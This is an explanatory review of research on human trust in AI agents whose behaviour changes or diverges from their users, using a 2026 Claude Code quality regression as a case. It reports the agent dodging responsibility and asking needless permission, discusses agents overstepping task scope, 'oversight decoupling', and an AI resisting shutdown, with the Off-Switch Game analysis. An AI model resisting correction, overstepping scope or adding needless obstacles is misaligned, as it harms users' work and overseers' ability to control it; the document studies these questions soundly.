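# Human Trust in AI Agents That Change Their Behaviour and Diverge from Their Human Teammates

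## What trust in a changing AI teammate means

Researchers in human factors, psychology and computer science study human trust in AI agents, including when people depend on them and when they are right to do so. An AI agent is a program that pursues a task for someone over several steps and chooses some of those steps itself. For decades, researchers studied machines that did one fixed job, such as holding an aircraft at its altitude. Many agents now learn, receive updates from their developers, revise their plans mid-task and state goals of their own. A person can spend weeks learning how such an agent behaves and then find that its behaviour has changed.

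Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip maker AMD, made that discovery in early 2026. Her engineers used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool in which the language model Claude reads and edits a team's code. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*, which takes its title from her words, reports that she drew on more than 6,800 coding sessions and concluded that the tool had become worse at hard problems since about February. She found that it had begun to edit code before studying it, and that cases in which it gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for needless permission had risen from none in early March to around ten a day.

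On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced users' complaints to three changes the company had made. On March 4, it had lowered the default amount of reasoning to cut long delays. On March 26, it had shipped an efficiency measure with a bug that, once a session had been idle for over an hour, deleted the record of Claude's earlier reasoning at every later turn. Claude then continued with less and less record of why it had made its choices. On April 16, Anthropic had added an instruction to keep replies short, which hurt code quality. The company had undone all three changes by April 20.

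So the complaints had a real basis. But Laurenzo had blamed the decline on a February setting that hid the model's reasoning from users, and Anthropic replied that this setting changed only the display. Anthropic's own list starts in March, so it doesn't explain any decline in February. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions another theory, that users had grown used to the tool and now noticed flaws they had once overlooked. An engineer in April thus knew a good deal about how Claude Code had worked in the winter, knew less about how it worked now, and had several competing explanations for the difference. When is trust in an agent like this justified? And what do people do when it changes, departs from their goals, or is no longer clearly their subordinate?

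### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Two definitions of trust dominate the subject. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, treat trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that an agent will help achieve her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, whose 1995 definition Lee and See quote, treat it as an intention, the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The truster expects the other party to do something that matters to her, whether or not she can monitor or control that party.

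Together, the definitions describe trust in the full sense as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that those actions will serve one's goals under uncertainty. Someone can have the expectation without the willingness. For example, they may expect good work from an agent but still refuse to give it access to a payroll system, because their expectation is not strong enough for the risk.

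Reliance is the observable act of depending on an agent, such as accepting its advice or letting it act unchecked. Lee and See distinguish it from trust because other factors also affect it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or switching it on may take more effort than it saves. Conversely, a programmer with a deadline may accept code she does not trust. An experiment that records only how often people accept an agent's advice therefore measures reliance, and researchers need further argument to draw conclusions about trust from it.

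Trustworthiness is the set of qualities in an agent that would justify trusting it. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman divide these qualities into ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability covers the skills that let the trusted party succeed in the domain. Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Benevolence is how far the trusted party's motives agree with the truster's.

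All three came under suspicion in the spring of 2026. The drop in code quality concerned ability. Integrity came into it through Anthropic's shifting explanations: as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, recounts, the company first implied that users were largely to blame, then presented some changes as made for their benefit, and only later acknowledged mistakes. Many users also suspected that Anthropic was rationing computing power at their expense, which is a doubt about benevolence. (Anthropic denied that it degrades its models on purpose.)

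Two of these suspicions are more about the company than the program. Lee and See argue that automation has no intentions of its own, so it can be benevolent only through the purpose its designers gave it. That account worked well enough for an autopilot, but it is less satisfactory for an agent that states an aim and then chooses how to pursue it, because the person has to judge the agent's stated intent as well as the maker's. A stated intent is what the agent or others say it is aiming at, and it may be false.

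Calibrated trust matches what the agent can and will do. Lee and See define calibration against capability alone. Trust that exceeds the agent's capability is overtrust and leads to misuse, and trust that falls short of it is distrust and leads to disuse. The definition here also includes what the agent will do, because an agent with its own aims may be able to help but do something else.

Lee and See also consider how closely trust follows changes in capability over time, which they call temporal specificity. Suppose an agent completes 90 per cent of its tasks in one month and 60 per cent in the next. A user who expects 75 per cent throughout is right about the two-month average but wrong about each month. She checks the agent's work too much in the first month and too little in the second, when she is more likely to miss its failures.

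### Sources of change

An agent may behave differently because it has learned from experience, because its developer has updated it, or because it has revised its plan during a task. These changes can look the same to the user, but they should affect her trust differently.

Learning is part of what people mean by autonomy. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) contrasts automation, which does a narrow job that someone programmed in advance, with autonomy, which can improve over time and adapt to situations nobody designed it for. Users may not be told what an agent has learned. If it learns gradually, its old track record also loses value gradually, so a user does best to give recent sessions more weight than older ones. Users may also suspect that an agent has learned something when it hasn't. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report written with military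 teams in view, describes concept drift, in which the system stays the same but the situation moves away from the ones it was trained on.

A developer's update can change an AI agent a great deal overnight, even if the model stays the same. All three of Anthropic's changes were to the product around the model, so a user who checked the model's name would have seen no difference. The changes also reached users at different times. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that symptoms varied widely depending on when people used the tool and which features they used. This makes both a user's own experience and other people's reports less reliable as evidence. *Trusting Intelligent Machines* (Andras, Esterle and colleagues, 2018) describes how trust in a new technology spreads from early adopters to their friends, who then don't have to test it themselves.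 When a tool varies by user and by week, a friend may be recommending a version that the listener will never use.

An update can make an agent more accurate and still do harm. Users form a mental model of when an agent succeeds, when it fails and what it will do next, and they use it to decide what to check. Suppose the old version handles 80 of 100 cases correctly and the new one handles 90, but five of the new version's ten errors are in cases the old version got right. The user has learned not to check those five. A compatible update adds no errors where the old version was right, so this one is not compatible, despite its better score. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) points to experiments in which such updates lowered the team's performance.

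When an agent replans, its way of working stays the same. Andras and colleagues give the example of a satellite navigation system that sends a driver down an unfamiliar road. A few such surprises can outweigh a long run of expected behaviour in the driver's mind, but if she hears that an accident has blocked the usual road, she can treat the detour as an exception and keep her picture of the system. Lyons and colleagues cite an experiment on a planner that proposed new routes for an unmanned aircraft. Participants complied twice as often when they could see the reason for the change, and trust no longer correlated with compliance. Perhaps people who could inspect the reason no longer had to rely on trust when deciding whether to comply.

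### Forms of divergence

Divergence is a gap between what an agent pursues or does and what its human teammate wants or expects. It can occur without any change in the agent's behaviour, and a change in behaviour need not cause it. The agent and the person may have different goals, or share a goal but rank their priorities differently, or agree on both while the agent acts in a way the person did not expect.

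People most often trust a machine because it has behaved as expected before and they expect it to do so again. Andras and colleagues call this inductive trust. Different goals undermine it, because the machine's past good behaviour may show only that cooperation suited its own goals at the time. They say the person then needs social trust, and has to reason strategically about how to get what she wants from a machine that acts for its own ends. They also describe moral trust, which rests on a shared sense of right and wrong strong enough to override this strategic reasoning, and note that AI research had left it largely unexplored.

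A conflict of priorities is milder and probably more common. The National Academies' committee gives the example of a military team whose members all want the mission to succeed but must weigh that against civilian safety. Anthropic's March 4 change is a more ordinary example. The company and its customers both wanted a useful coding tool, but the company put more weight on speed, and customers told it they would rather wait for better answers.

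An AI agent's unexpected methods are hard to judge because they can be a sign of superior skill. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, made effective moves that expert players could not explain, though its goal of winning was not in doubt. The National Academies committee warns that people may distrust an AI system because it acts on a wider range of information than they have. The committee counts the result as misaligned goals, but in many such cases the person and the system still have the same goal and differ only in the information they have.

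Distinguishing an agent's ability from its goals matters because greater ability is a reason to trust the agent more only if it shares the person's goal. An agent with a different goal becomes more dangerous to her as its ability grows, so a long record of competence is not reassuring.

### Who holds the power

In a team of a person and a machine, the person usually holds the power. This power asymmetry has three parts. The person has decision authority, the right to act without another party's approval, while the machine acts within limits she sets. She can stop or replace the machine, but it cannot stop or replace her. Finally, the team exists to serve her ends, and she gains or loses by the outcome.

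Older research on automation could assume all this because it was true of the machines being studied. Lyons and colleagues describe automation as having no authority over the conditions in which it operates. A designer or operator sets those conditions beforehand, and the human supervises. For simplicity, Lee and See describe reliance as a choice between engaging the automation and disengaging it, which assumes that a person can turn it on or off. And because the automation had no intentions, researchers didn't need to ask what it stood to lose.

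An experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), which Lee and See review, compared trust in a human partner with trust in a machine. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some believed they were handing it to an automatic controller and others to a second operator, but the same controller ran the pump in both cases. Those who thought they had a human partner delegated more readily when they believed that others saw them as less trustworthy. This belief did not affect delegation to the machine. The suggested explanation is that people share responsibility with a human partner but keep all of it when the partner is a machine.

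Even then, the right to intervene did not always give people control. Lee and See recall the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a faulty navigation system carry it off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. The crew could have taken over at any moment but did not know that they needed to. In the Claude Code case, human control over the agent was split between users and Anthropic. Users could restore the higher reasoning setting themselves (most left it at the new default), but the bug of March 26 persisted until Anthropic shipped a fix. A customer can leave, but that is a weaker power than being able to decide how the agent will behave.

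Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's definition of trust includes cases where the truster has no control over the other party. Automation researchers had little use for that part of the definition, but it matters again when an agent can act before anyone approves, or when a person must follow its decisions. Theories of deference and reciprocity address those cases.

### From tools to teammates

The question of what it means to trust an AI teammate arose as researchers began to describe machines as members of a team. In an article that came out of a May 2018 workshop at Edinburgh Napier University, Andras and colleagues observed that work on strategic trust had covered people trusting people and machines trusting machines, but not yet people trusting machines. Lyons and colleagues later illustrated the difference between trusting a tool and trusting a teammate with a pilot who lets an autopilot fly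 the plane without worry but would recoil if an autonomous drone replaced his wingman on a dangerous mission. In 2022 the National Academies' committee pointed out that most of the literature on teams, AI and automation assumes a shared goal, and said this assumption merits examination. It also noted that team members do not have complete control over one another.

"Teammate" may not be the right word. Lyons and colleagues themselves hold that machines are deterministic, so whether one counts as automated or autonomous depends on the observer. Andras and colleagues warn that people read too much into their relationships with machines, particularly opaque ones, and think of them in social or moral terms without justification. Relational and team-awareness theories give more weight to the comparison with human teams. A minimal definition avoids the dispute by describing a human-AI team as at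 least one person and one AI agent with interdependent tasks and a nominally common goal. "Nominally" allows for the agent having a different goal or doing something else.

Most research on human-AI teaming has not focused on conflict between the goals of person and machine. Kargarnovin and colleagues reviewed 104 peer-reviewed studies from 2015 to 2025, defining teaming as work towards shared goals. Of these studies, 22 per cent belonged to no particular industry, 19 per cent concerned games and entertainment, 12 per cent aviation, military and defence operations, 11 per cent emergency response and 9 per cent healthcare. The main topic was performance in 24 studies, trust in 15 and autonomy, which includes who may delegate and who may override, in eight. The review has no separate category for goal conflict.

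These proportions show where researchers have looked but little about the quality of the evidence, because Kargarnovin and colleagues did not formally appraise individual studies. They call for more research that follows teams over time and in real settings. Their search closed in August 2025, about half a year before Anthropic lowered the reasoning setting in Claude Code, and included only peer-reviewed research with human participants. It therefore excluded developers' records, incident reports and users' complaints, and would have excluded Laurenzo's session logs.

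## Theories of trust in an agent that keeps changing

The simplest theory treats trust as a running estimate of an agent's reliability, the share of tasks it completes successfully. A person starts with a guess, raises it after each success and lowers it after each failure. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, model trust with a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two totals, α and β. Each success adds to α, and each failure adds to β. The predicted level of trust is the mean of the curve, α/(α+β). A success and a failure can add different amounts, and these amounts vary from person to person.

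Guo and Yang chose this formula because it reproduces three findings from earlier experiments: a person's trust depends heavily on what it was a moment before, failures usually affect trust more than successes do, and trust stabilizes as the person keeps using the same machine.

### A worked example

Suppose a user knows nothing about a new agent. She starts with Beta(1,1), which treats every level of reliability as equally likely, and adds one to the first number for each success and one to the second for each failure. After 80 successes in 100 tasks she has Beta(81,21), and her estimate of the agent's reliability is 81/102, or 0.79. Then an update cuts its reliability to 0.5, and it completes 10 of the next 20 tasks. She now has Beta(91,31) and an estimate of 0.75. If the agent kept succeeding half the time, her estimate would not fall to 0.60 until almost 200 tasks after the update.

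Her estimate is also far too confident. The standard deviation of the curve is about 0.04 both before and after the update, so the agent's true reliability is now six standard deviations below her estimate. The formula goes wrong because it ignores the order of events. Ten failures in the last 20 tasks have the same effect as ten failures scattered over all 120, although only the first pattern suggests that something has changed.

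She could count only the last 20 tasks, which would give her the correct answer of 0.50. But so short a record is noisy when the agent is stable. At a reliability of 0.8, the success rate over 20 tasks has a standard deviation of about 0.09, and about one time in five the agent will complete 70 per cent or less by chance. A user of this method would often think that a stable agent had got worse. As a compromise, she could gradually reduce the weight of old tasks. If each new task cuts the weight of all earlier ones by 5 per cent, her estimate falls to about 0.61 after the 20 bad tasks, and its standard deviation is about 0.06 when the agent is stable.

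If she knows when the agent changed, she can improve her estimate by keeping the old one as a starting guess but giving it the weight of only ten tasks, Beta(8,2). After 10 successes in 20 tasks, her estimate is then 0.60, and she could still rely on her full record until the update. The date of an update is therefore useful even when the developer can't say what the update will do. Users of Claude Code could not have used this method in March, because Anthropic did not publish the dates of its three changes until April 23.

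Giving failures more weight doesn't solve the problem. In one illustration, Guo and Yang let a failure count two and a half times as much as a success. With those weights, the user's estimate is 0.61 after the first 100 tasks and 0.54 after the next 20. She is too pessimistic about the good agent and still slow to notice the bad one. More experience would not correct her pessimism, because trust eventually settles at rwˢ/(rwˢ + (1−r)wᶠ), where r is the agent's reliability and wˢ and wᶠ are the weights of a success and a failure. For an agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time, this value is 0.62. The result assumes that r never changes, so the theory predicts that trust will become stable only if the agent's reliability is stable.

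### How well people fit the formula

Guo and Yang tested the formula on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' pictures. A detector that was 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable helped them, and they rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The formula's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, smaller than that of two earlier models.

A larger experiment, Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, gave 130 participants a similar task and a worse detector, which was right on 62 to 70 per cent of trials. Participants could accept its alert or switch screens and check for themselves, at the expense of a tracking task on the first screen. The researchers then sorted people by how much they trusted the detector on average and how far their ratings departed from the formula. They found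 three groups:

| Group | People | Typical error of the formula | Share of trials in which they checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 | 0.057 | 51% |
| Disbelievers | 25 | 0.064 | 78% |
| Oscillators | 14 | 0.243 | 54% |

The group names are a little misleading, because the disbelievers also fit the formula closely. They differ in how little they trusted the detector. Their fitted weights make one failure count about 15 times as much as one success. Only the oscillators, about a tenth of the participants, fit the formula badly. Their trust rose and fell in ways that the detector's record doesn't explain.

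A good fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers re-estimated each person's parameters after every trial, using the ratings the person had already given. This makes it easy to predict someone whose trust hardly moves, and on average the Bayesian decision makers' trust probably did not move much. Their fitted starting totals were about 232 and 128, while each trial added only about two. Their initial attitude therefore had the same weight as about 170 trials, more than the whole experiment contained, though averages can hide large differences between individuals. In this group, a failure also counted slightly less than a success, contrary to the usual finding.

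Chung and Yang also tried to predict a person's group from their personality and expectations. Disbelievers expected less of automation before they began, and oscillators scored higher on extraversion and positive mood. The model was right 70 per cent of the time. But 70 per cent of the participants were Bayesian decision makers, so assigning everyone to that group would have been about as accurate across the whole sample.

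Together, the two experiments support the claim that most people's trust in a stable machine is steady and roughly follows the formula. But neither experiment changed the detector's reliability while a person was using it, so they don't show whether people react to an update as slowly as the user in the example or start to discount their old experience once they suspect a change.

### Trust as a series of exchanges

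Someone also has to decide what counts as a success in the formula. This is easy for a threat detector, but an agent can complete its task and still fail the person it works for. In 2021, Erin Chiou and John Lee, who also co-wrote Lee and See, proposed a theory that starts from the relationship between the person and the agent. The National Academies committee adopted much of it a year later. In their account, a person and an agent meet in a series of situations in which each has choices and the outcome depends on both. The person's trust grows or shrinks depending on how well the outcomes serve her goals. Chiou and Lee put the most weight on responsivity, the degree to which the agent adapts effectively to the person and the situation.

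Chiou and Lee describe each exchange with a table that lists what the person and the agent each get from every combination of their choices, usually two apiece. The table helps distinguish coordination from cooperation. Suppose an engineer and a coding agent both need to edit a file. Either can go first as long as they don't overwrite each other's work, so they only have to coordinate. Now suppose the engineer wants a quick patch before a demonstration, but the agent has instructions to keep the code easy to maintain, which takes longer. One goal has to give way to the other, which calls for cooperation. The engineer may learn very little about what the agent will do here from a record of 80 successes in 100 tasks if the two goals never conflicted in those tasks.

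People often learn about each other from what psychologists call strain tests, situations in which helping means giving something up. A colleague who stays late to fix someone else's mistake reveals more about themselves than one who helps when it is convenient. It is less clear what a person can learn from an AI agent's help in such a situation. An agent that drops its own work to help may not be giving up anything it was pursuing, because its developer may have trained it to put the user's latest request first. Its help would then reflect the developer's priorities, which could change with the next update.

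This theory also explains why calibrated trust doesn't always improve a team's results. If a person and an agent make mistakes on the same cases, knowing when the agent will fail doesn't help her, because her own answer would be wrong too. And it can be right to rely on an agent that does a job worse than she would, if that frees her for something more important. In Chung and Yang's experiment, for example, the disbelievers checked the detector far more often than the Bayesian decision makers did, but their detection scores were not significantly better, and their tracking scores were about a fifth lower.

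The National Academies committee suspects that distrust is different from low trust. On its working hypothesis, a person who suspects that a teammate has been hacked or is working against her begins to look for signs of bad faith instead of reasons to rely on it. Research on human teams gives this some support. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) cites behavioural experiments in which people kept relying on a capable partner who sometimes made mistakes, but quickly withdrew when they inferred deception or misaligned intent. A formula that gives all failures the same weight can't represent this difference. The same wrong answer might lower a user's trust slightly if she blames a bug, but destroy it if she thinks the company is cutting costs at her expense.

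The weakness of Chiou and Lee's theory is that responsivity is hard to measure. *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, a later work by Chiou and another researcher, Jessica Lee, proposes five criteria for a test. An agent should, for example, anticipate its human partner's needs, notice changes in its surroundings and say in good time when it lacks the resources for a task. The last criterion is that the agent should put shared goals, such as a commander's, above the local goals of the person beside it when the two conflict. An agent could therefore score well on responsivity because it refused to do what its immediate user wanted. The organisation might call this trustworthy while the user trusted the agent less, and a single score would not show whose trust it deserved. Chiou and Jessica Lee found support for their criteria in existing studies, but had yet to test the finished instrument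 on people.

### When updating makes things worse

Both theories assume that the more a person sees of an agent, the better she will understand it, even if she learns slowly. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, March 2026) argues that with current agents, experience may sometimes move a person's understanding further from what the agent is doing.

Lou and colleagues start from team situation awareness, a theory of how teammates maintain a shared understanding of their work. Each member perceives what is happening, works out what it means and predicts what will happen next. When events contradict someone's expectations, the team discusses the difference and corrects its mental models, so the members' understanding should converge over time. Lou and colleagues point out that this works only if what the team is tracking is stable enough for the corrections to catch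 up. They argue that three kinds of uncertainty make AI agents too unstable for this.

Trajectory uncertainty arises within a single task. An agent asked to fix a bug may rewrite a library, hand part of the work to another program and then change course, so nobody can know the whole path until it has finished. Epistemic uncertainty concerns each of the agent's outputs. An explanation may be fluent and consistent but have little evidence behind it, and many outputs, such as plans and summaries, have no single correct answer to check against. Regime uncertainty arises between tasks, when an update, a new instruction, access to a new tool or stored information about the user changes the agent's abilities, constraints or objectives.

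There is good evidence for both regime uncertainty and epistemic uncertainty. Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code are a documented case of the first. For the second, Chen and colleagues review studies in which users formed incomplete or wrong mental models of AI systems and took fluent or confident output as a sign that it was correct. Trajectory uncertainty is almost true by definition of an agent that chooses its own steps, though how much trouble it causes will depend on the task.

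More controversially, Lou and colleagues argue that these uncertainties can in several ways lead a team to amplify misunderstandings rather than correct them. An agent may revise its picture of a task faster than the person can follow, and because its early steps restrict its later ones, a small misunderstanding can grow as the agent builds on it. They call this asynchronous updating. A plausible intermediate result may also anchor the person, so she stops looking for alternatives. If each step looks reasonable given the one before, she may never see a reason to object, even though the work has drifted far from what she wanted.

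Another mechanism is feedback endogeneity. The agent adapts to the person's reactions, but its own earlier output shaped those reactions, so the two can come to agree on a wrong picture. Finally, the agent's priorities may shift again after the person corrects her mental model, leaving the correction out of date. Lou and colleagues call this corrective obsolescence.

Lou and colleagues present their paper as a commentary and report no new data. Anchoring has the most direct support, because they cite experiments in which an algorithm's advice anchored people's reasoning even when people had chances to correct it. But those experiments concern separate pieces of advice, while the argument depends on errors building up over a long task. Corrective obsolescence resembles an effect seen in experiments on AI updates, where habits learned with the old version can hurt performance with the new one.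 For asynchronous updating and feedback endogeneity, Lou and colleagues mostly offer reasons to expect an effect, and they list its size and conditions among their questions for research.

Suppose an agent's behaviour moves 5 points further from a user's picture of it in each round, and she then closes a quarter of the gap. The gap grows at first but levels off at 20 points, measured just after each move, so being slower than the agent leaves her permanently behind but not increasingly so. For the gap to keep growing, it must itself make the agent move further away. If her mistaken reactions push the agent off course by 40 per cent of the gap in each round, and she then closes a quarter of the wider gap, it still grows by 5 per cent per round. The paper's strongest claim therefore depends on feedback endogeneity, or on something else that makes large errors harder to correct than small ones,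 and this is also where the evidence is weakest.

Lou and colleagues also warn of "oversight decoupling", in which a supervisor may see that an agent's results are sensible and conclude that she is in control, although she can't see how the agent is now making its decisions. This warning requires less evidence because it doesn't depend on the gap growing. The Claude Code episode is a partial example. Users couldn't see that a bug was deleting the record of Claude's earlier reasoning, but they did notice that the code got worse. A change in how an agent makes decisions would be harder to notice if its visible results remained as good as before.

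Their remedy is to grant authority in stages. An agent would need fresh approval before it went beyond a task's original scope, committed resources irreversibly or delegated work to outside tools. These checkpoints help even if the person's mental model is wrong, because they limit what the agent can do before she looks again. They help less if an anchored supervisor approves whatever looks reasonable.

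### Enough trust for the situation

Much of the research on damaged trust is about how a machine can win it back. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, argue that this approach starts too late, citing reviews in which apologies, explanations and promises had mixed results. They propose "trust satisficing", which means keeping trust good enough for the task at hand. The amount needed changes with the situation. For example, a rescue worker may be happy to let a slow robot map an empty building on its own, but should need far more trust before letting an unreliable drone fly close to civilians.

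When people trust a robot too little, the team can try to raise their trust, for example by having it explain itself or complete some tasks successfully. When they trust it too much for a task it may not manage, a timely warning can lower their trust. The team can also reduce how much trust it needs by giving the human more control. Webb and Hunt want teams to agree before a mission on when the human should take more control. For instance, they think a robot watching a building should hand the decision to a person if it comes across a civilian who needs help, because they regard conflicts between values as a human responsibility.

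With this approach, a team that knows the stakes can often choose the right level of control without knowing exactly how far an update has changed the agent. Suppose checking an agent's work takes 10 minutes and always catches a failure, while a missed failure wastes 30 minutes. Skipping the check saves time on average only if the agent's reliability is above 0.67. The user from the earlier example, who estimated reliability at 0.75 when it was 0.50, would stop checking when she shouldn't. But if a missed failure wasted 15 minutes, the threshold would be 0.33, and she would be right not to check. If it wasted 200 minutes, the threshold would be 0.95, and she would be right to check. Her error leads to the wrong choice only when the threshold falls between her estimate and the true reliability.

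The plan for managing trust during a mission is more speculative. Webb and Hunt would have each robot maintain one model of how much it trusts its teammates and another of how much they trust it. The robot would infer their trust from signs such as closer monitoring, more frequent overrides or people keeping their distance. Webb and Hunt have tested one possible sign in an experiment with 22 participants. Each participant worked with two mobile robots in a space of about 200 square metres, and the researchers deliberately interrupted communication with the robots. Changes in participants' trust correlated with how closely their movements matched those of the robot they used most. After a robot failed to come, one participant said they would have died if the gas leak had been real.

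A correlation in such a small group can't establish whether lost trust disrupted the shared movement or the reverse. The experiment also didn't test the complete system, in which robots would act on what they measured. Giving an agent a target for its user's trust is also risky, because the agent could reach the target by seeming more trustworthy without being so. Webb and Hunt partly allow for this by including ways to lower trust. Reducing the agent's autonomy is safer in this respect, because it protects the user even if she misjudges the agent.

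### How trust spreads in a team

Most of these theories concern one person and one agent, but people at work also hear what their colleagues think. *TIP* (2023) extends the Beta formula to teams of several people and several robots. A person still updates her trust after each success or failure she witnesses. When a teammate tells her how much he trusts a robot, she also compares his trust with her own and adjusts hers. *TIP* reports that this model predicted people's trust significantly better than one based on direct experience alone. The model assumes that teammates report their trust honestly and as a single number.

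*Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams* (Renata and Lee, 2026) simulated crews whose members took turns interacting, had their own experiences with an automated system and talked about it. Their levels of trust in the system drifted apart, although they might be expected to converge if people move towards each other's opinions whenever they talk. Renata and Lee say this is consistent with data from human participants. They call the behaviour contingent, meaning that small early disturbances can lead a team to very different end points. Earlier studies assumed that trust converges, but they typically lasted hours or days, while Renata and Lee have in mind missions as long as a journey into deep space.

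Crew members' trust in the same system could diverge through differences in how much they use it. If one crew member sees the system fail on her first turn, she may avoid it afterwards and miss the successes that would have changed her mind. A colleague who has a lucky start may use it constantly and learn much more about it. A simulation can show that this divergence is possible under its assumptions, but not how common it is in real teams.

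Renata and Lee suggest structured debriefs or a shared display of the system's performance. Both should help when everyone uses the same system and has seen different parts of its record. But if two engineers have different versions of a coding tool, they may disagree about it and both be right. A debrief that brought them to a common view would make at least one engineer's trust less well calibrated. A shared display for such a team would need to list the version and settings behind each result.

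People also carry trust over from one agent to another. *System-Wide Trust (SWT) Versus Component-Specific Trust (CST) in Multi-Agent Human–Agent Teams* (Chung and Yang, 2026) reports an experiment on teams with several agents. Assimilation, in which people judge the agents as more alike than they are, was more common than contrast, in which they exaggerate the differences, though individuals varied a good deal. Where assimilation occurs, a bad update to one agent could lower users' trust in the others even though those agents had not changed.

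## Theories of trust when the human does not hold all the power

Many remedies for misplaced trust assume that the human can take back control. Webb and Hunt would give the human more control when a team doubts its robot, and Lou and colleagues would make an agent wait for approval before going beyond a task's original scope. Neither remedy helps someone who can't stop the agent, perhaps because it acts too quickly, someone else runs it, or she has to follow its decisions. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an AI system that resists shutdown to an employee who ignores criticism and is crafty enough to avoid being fired. A company can usually take a chance on a new employee because it can dismiss him later. If it couldn't, it would need some other reason to expect him to respect its interests. Someone who can't stop an AI agent would need such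 a reason too.

### Good will and self-interest

Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) argued that moral philosophers had focused too much on contracts. Contracts suit adults of roughly equal power, who can penalise each other for a breach. They also cover only what the parties thought to mention. People who hire a plumber, for example, don't ask for a promise not to plant explosives in the drains. An infant can't bargain with its parents or punish them, but depends on them for everything. Baier thought a theory of trust should start from cases like this.

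Annette Baier describes trust as accepting that someone could harm you while not expecting them to. For her, trust depends on the other person's good will, which makes it different from counting on their habits. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. A programmer who counts on a coding agent because it worked well last week is in much the same position. That may be enough as long as the programmer can step in when the agent's behaviour changes. A programmer who can't step in needs grounds to think that the agent will serve their interests in situations its record doesn't cover.

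A person who trusts an agent also has to give it some discretion. Baier describes trusting someone as putting something in their care and letting them judge how to look after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has gone beyond what the parents entrusted to him, however kind his motives. An agent that rewrites a library to fix one bug oversteps in the same way. Discretion also makes abuse harder to detect, because a harmful choice can pass for an honest mistake. The truster can reduce this risk by watching more closely, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that beyond some point, more monitoring and constraint mean less trust.

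A child can still have good reason to trust a parent. According to Baier, this is because the child's health and success are also good for the parent, so a parent who damaged them would harm himself too. This doesn't guarantee that they will agree on what is best for the child, but it removes the suspicion of ill will. The parent is also vulnerable to the child, only slightly at first but more as the child grows up.

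Russell Hardin, a political scientist, offered a more calculating reason for trust, which he called encapsulated interest. InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, quotes his definition from *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002). One person trusts another because she thinks he wants their relationship to continue and so has his own reasons to take her interests seriously. A mechanic who depends on repeat customers will repair the brakes properly, even though the customer may not find out for months whether he did. Critics object that some people are trustworthy because of their moral character, even towards a stranger they will never meet again.

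Complete power over someone makes trust unnecessary. *Trust, Distrust, and Power* (Farrell, 2004) recounts Hardin's example of a person holding a gun to someone's head, who can be so certain of obedience that trust is irrelevant. Similarly, if an agent under complete control behaves well only because people can see everything it does and shut it down, its good record is weak evidence of how it will act once they can't.

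Baier's account suggests looking for goals that the agent and the person share, while Hardin's suggests looking for a relationship that the agent has reason to continue. Game theory can make both ideas more precise.

### An agent that is unsure what the human wants

Shared goals give an agent a reason to serve a person's interests, but not necessarily a reason to accept her corrections. If the agent is sure it knows what she wants, her off switch is only an obstacle to the goal they share. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that uncertainty about what she wants can give the agent a reason to let her switch it off. In the game, a robot aims to do what is best for a human but doesn't know how much a proposed action is worth to her. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or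 switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. She knows which it is, but makes the wrong choice with probability *e*.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a human who never errs | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Ask a human who errs at rate *e* | 10(1 − *e*) | −10*e* | 6 − 10*e* |

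A human who never errs allows only good actions, so asking her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she errs with probability *e*, she blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones, which reduces the value to 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 6 − 10*e*. Acting at once is worth 2, so deferring to her is better only if *e* is below 0.4. The robot defers because her decision gives it new information. If she chose at random, asking her would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to act without asking.

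Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting for the human to decide is never worse for the robot than its other options, and it is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. If the robot is certain what the action is worth, waiting is best only if the human never errs. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows roughly what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

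They also derive a formula for the robot's gain from waiting when its beliefs about the action's worth follow a normal curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain is σ²E[π′] − |μ|P(C), where π is the probability that the human lets an action go ahead, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with the action's true worth, and P(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The σ² term is what the robot gains because her choices depend on what the action is worth. The |μ| term is what it would lose if she overruled it just as often but at random. The robot is therefore more willing to wait when it is more uncertain, and less willing when the human is less rational.

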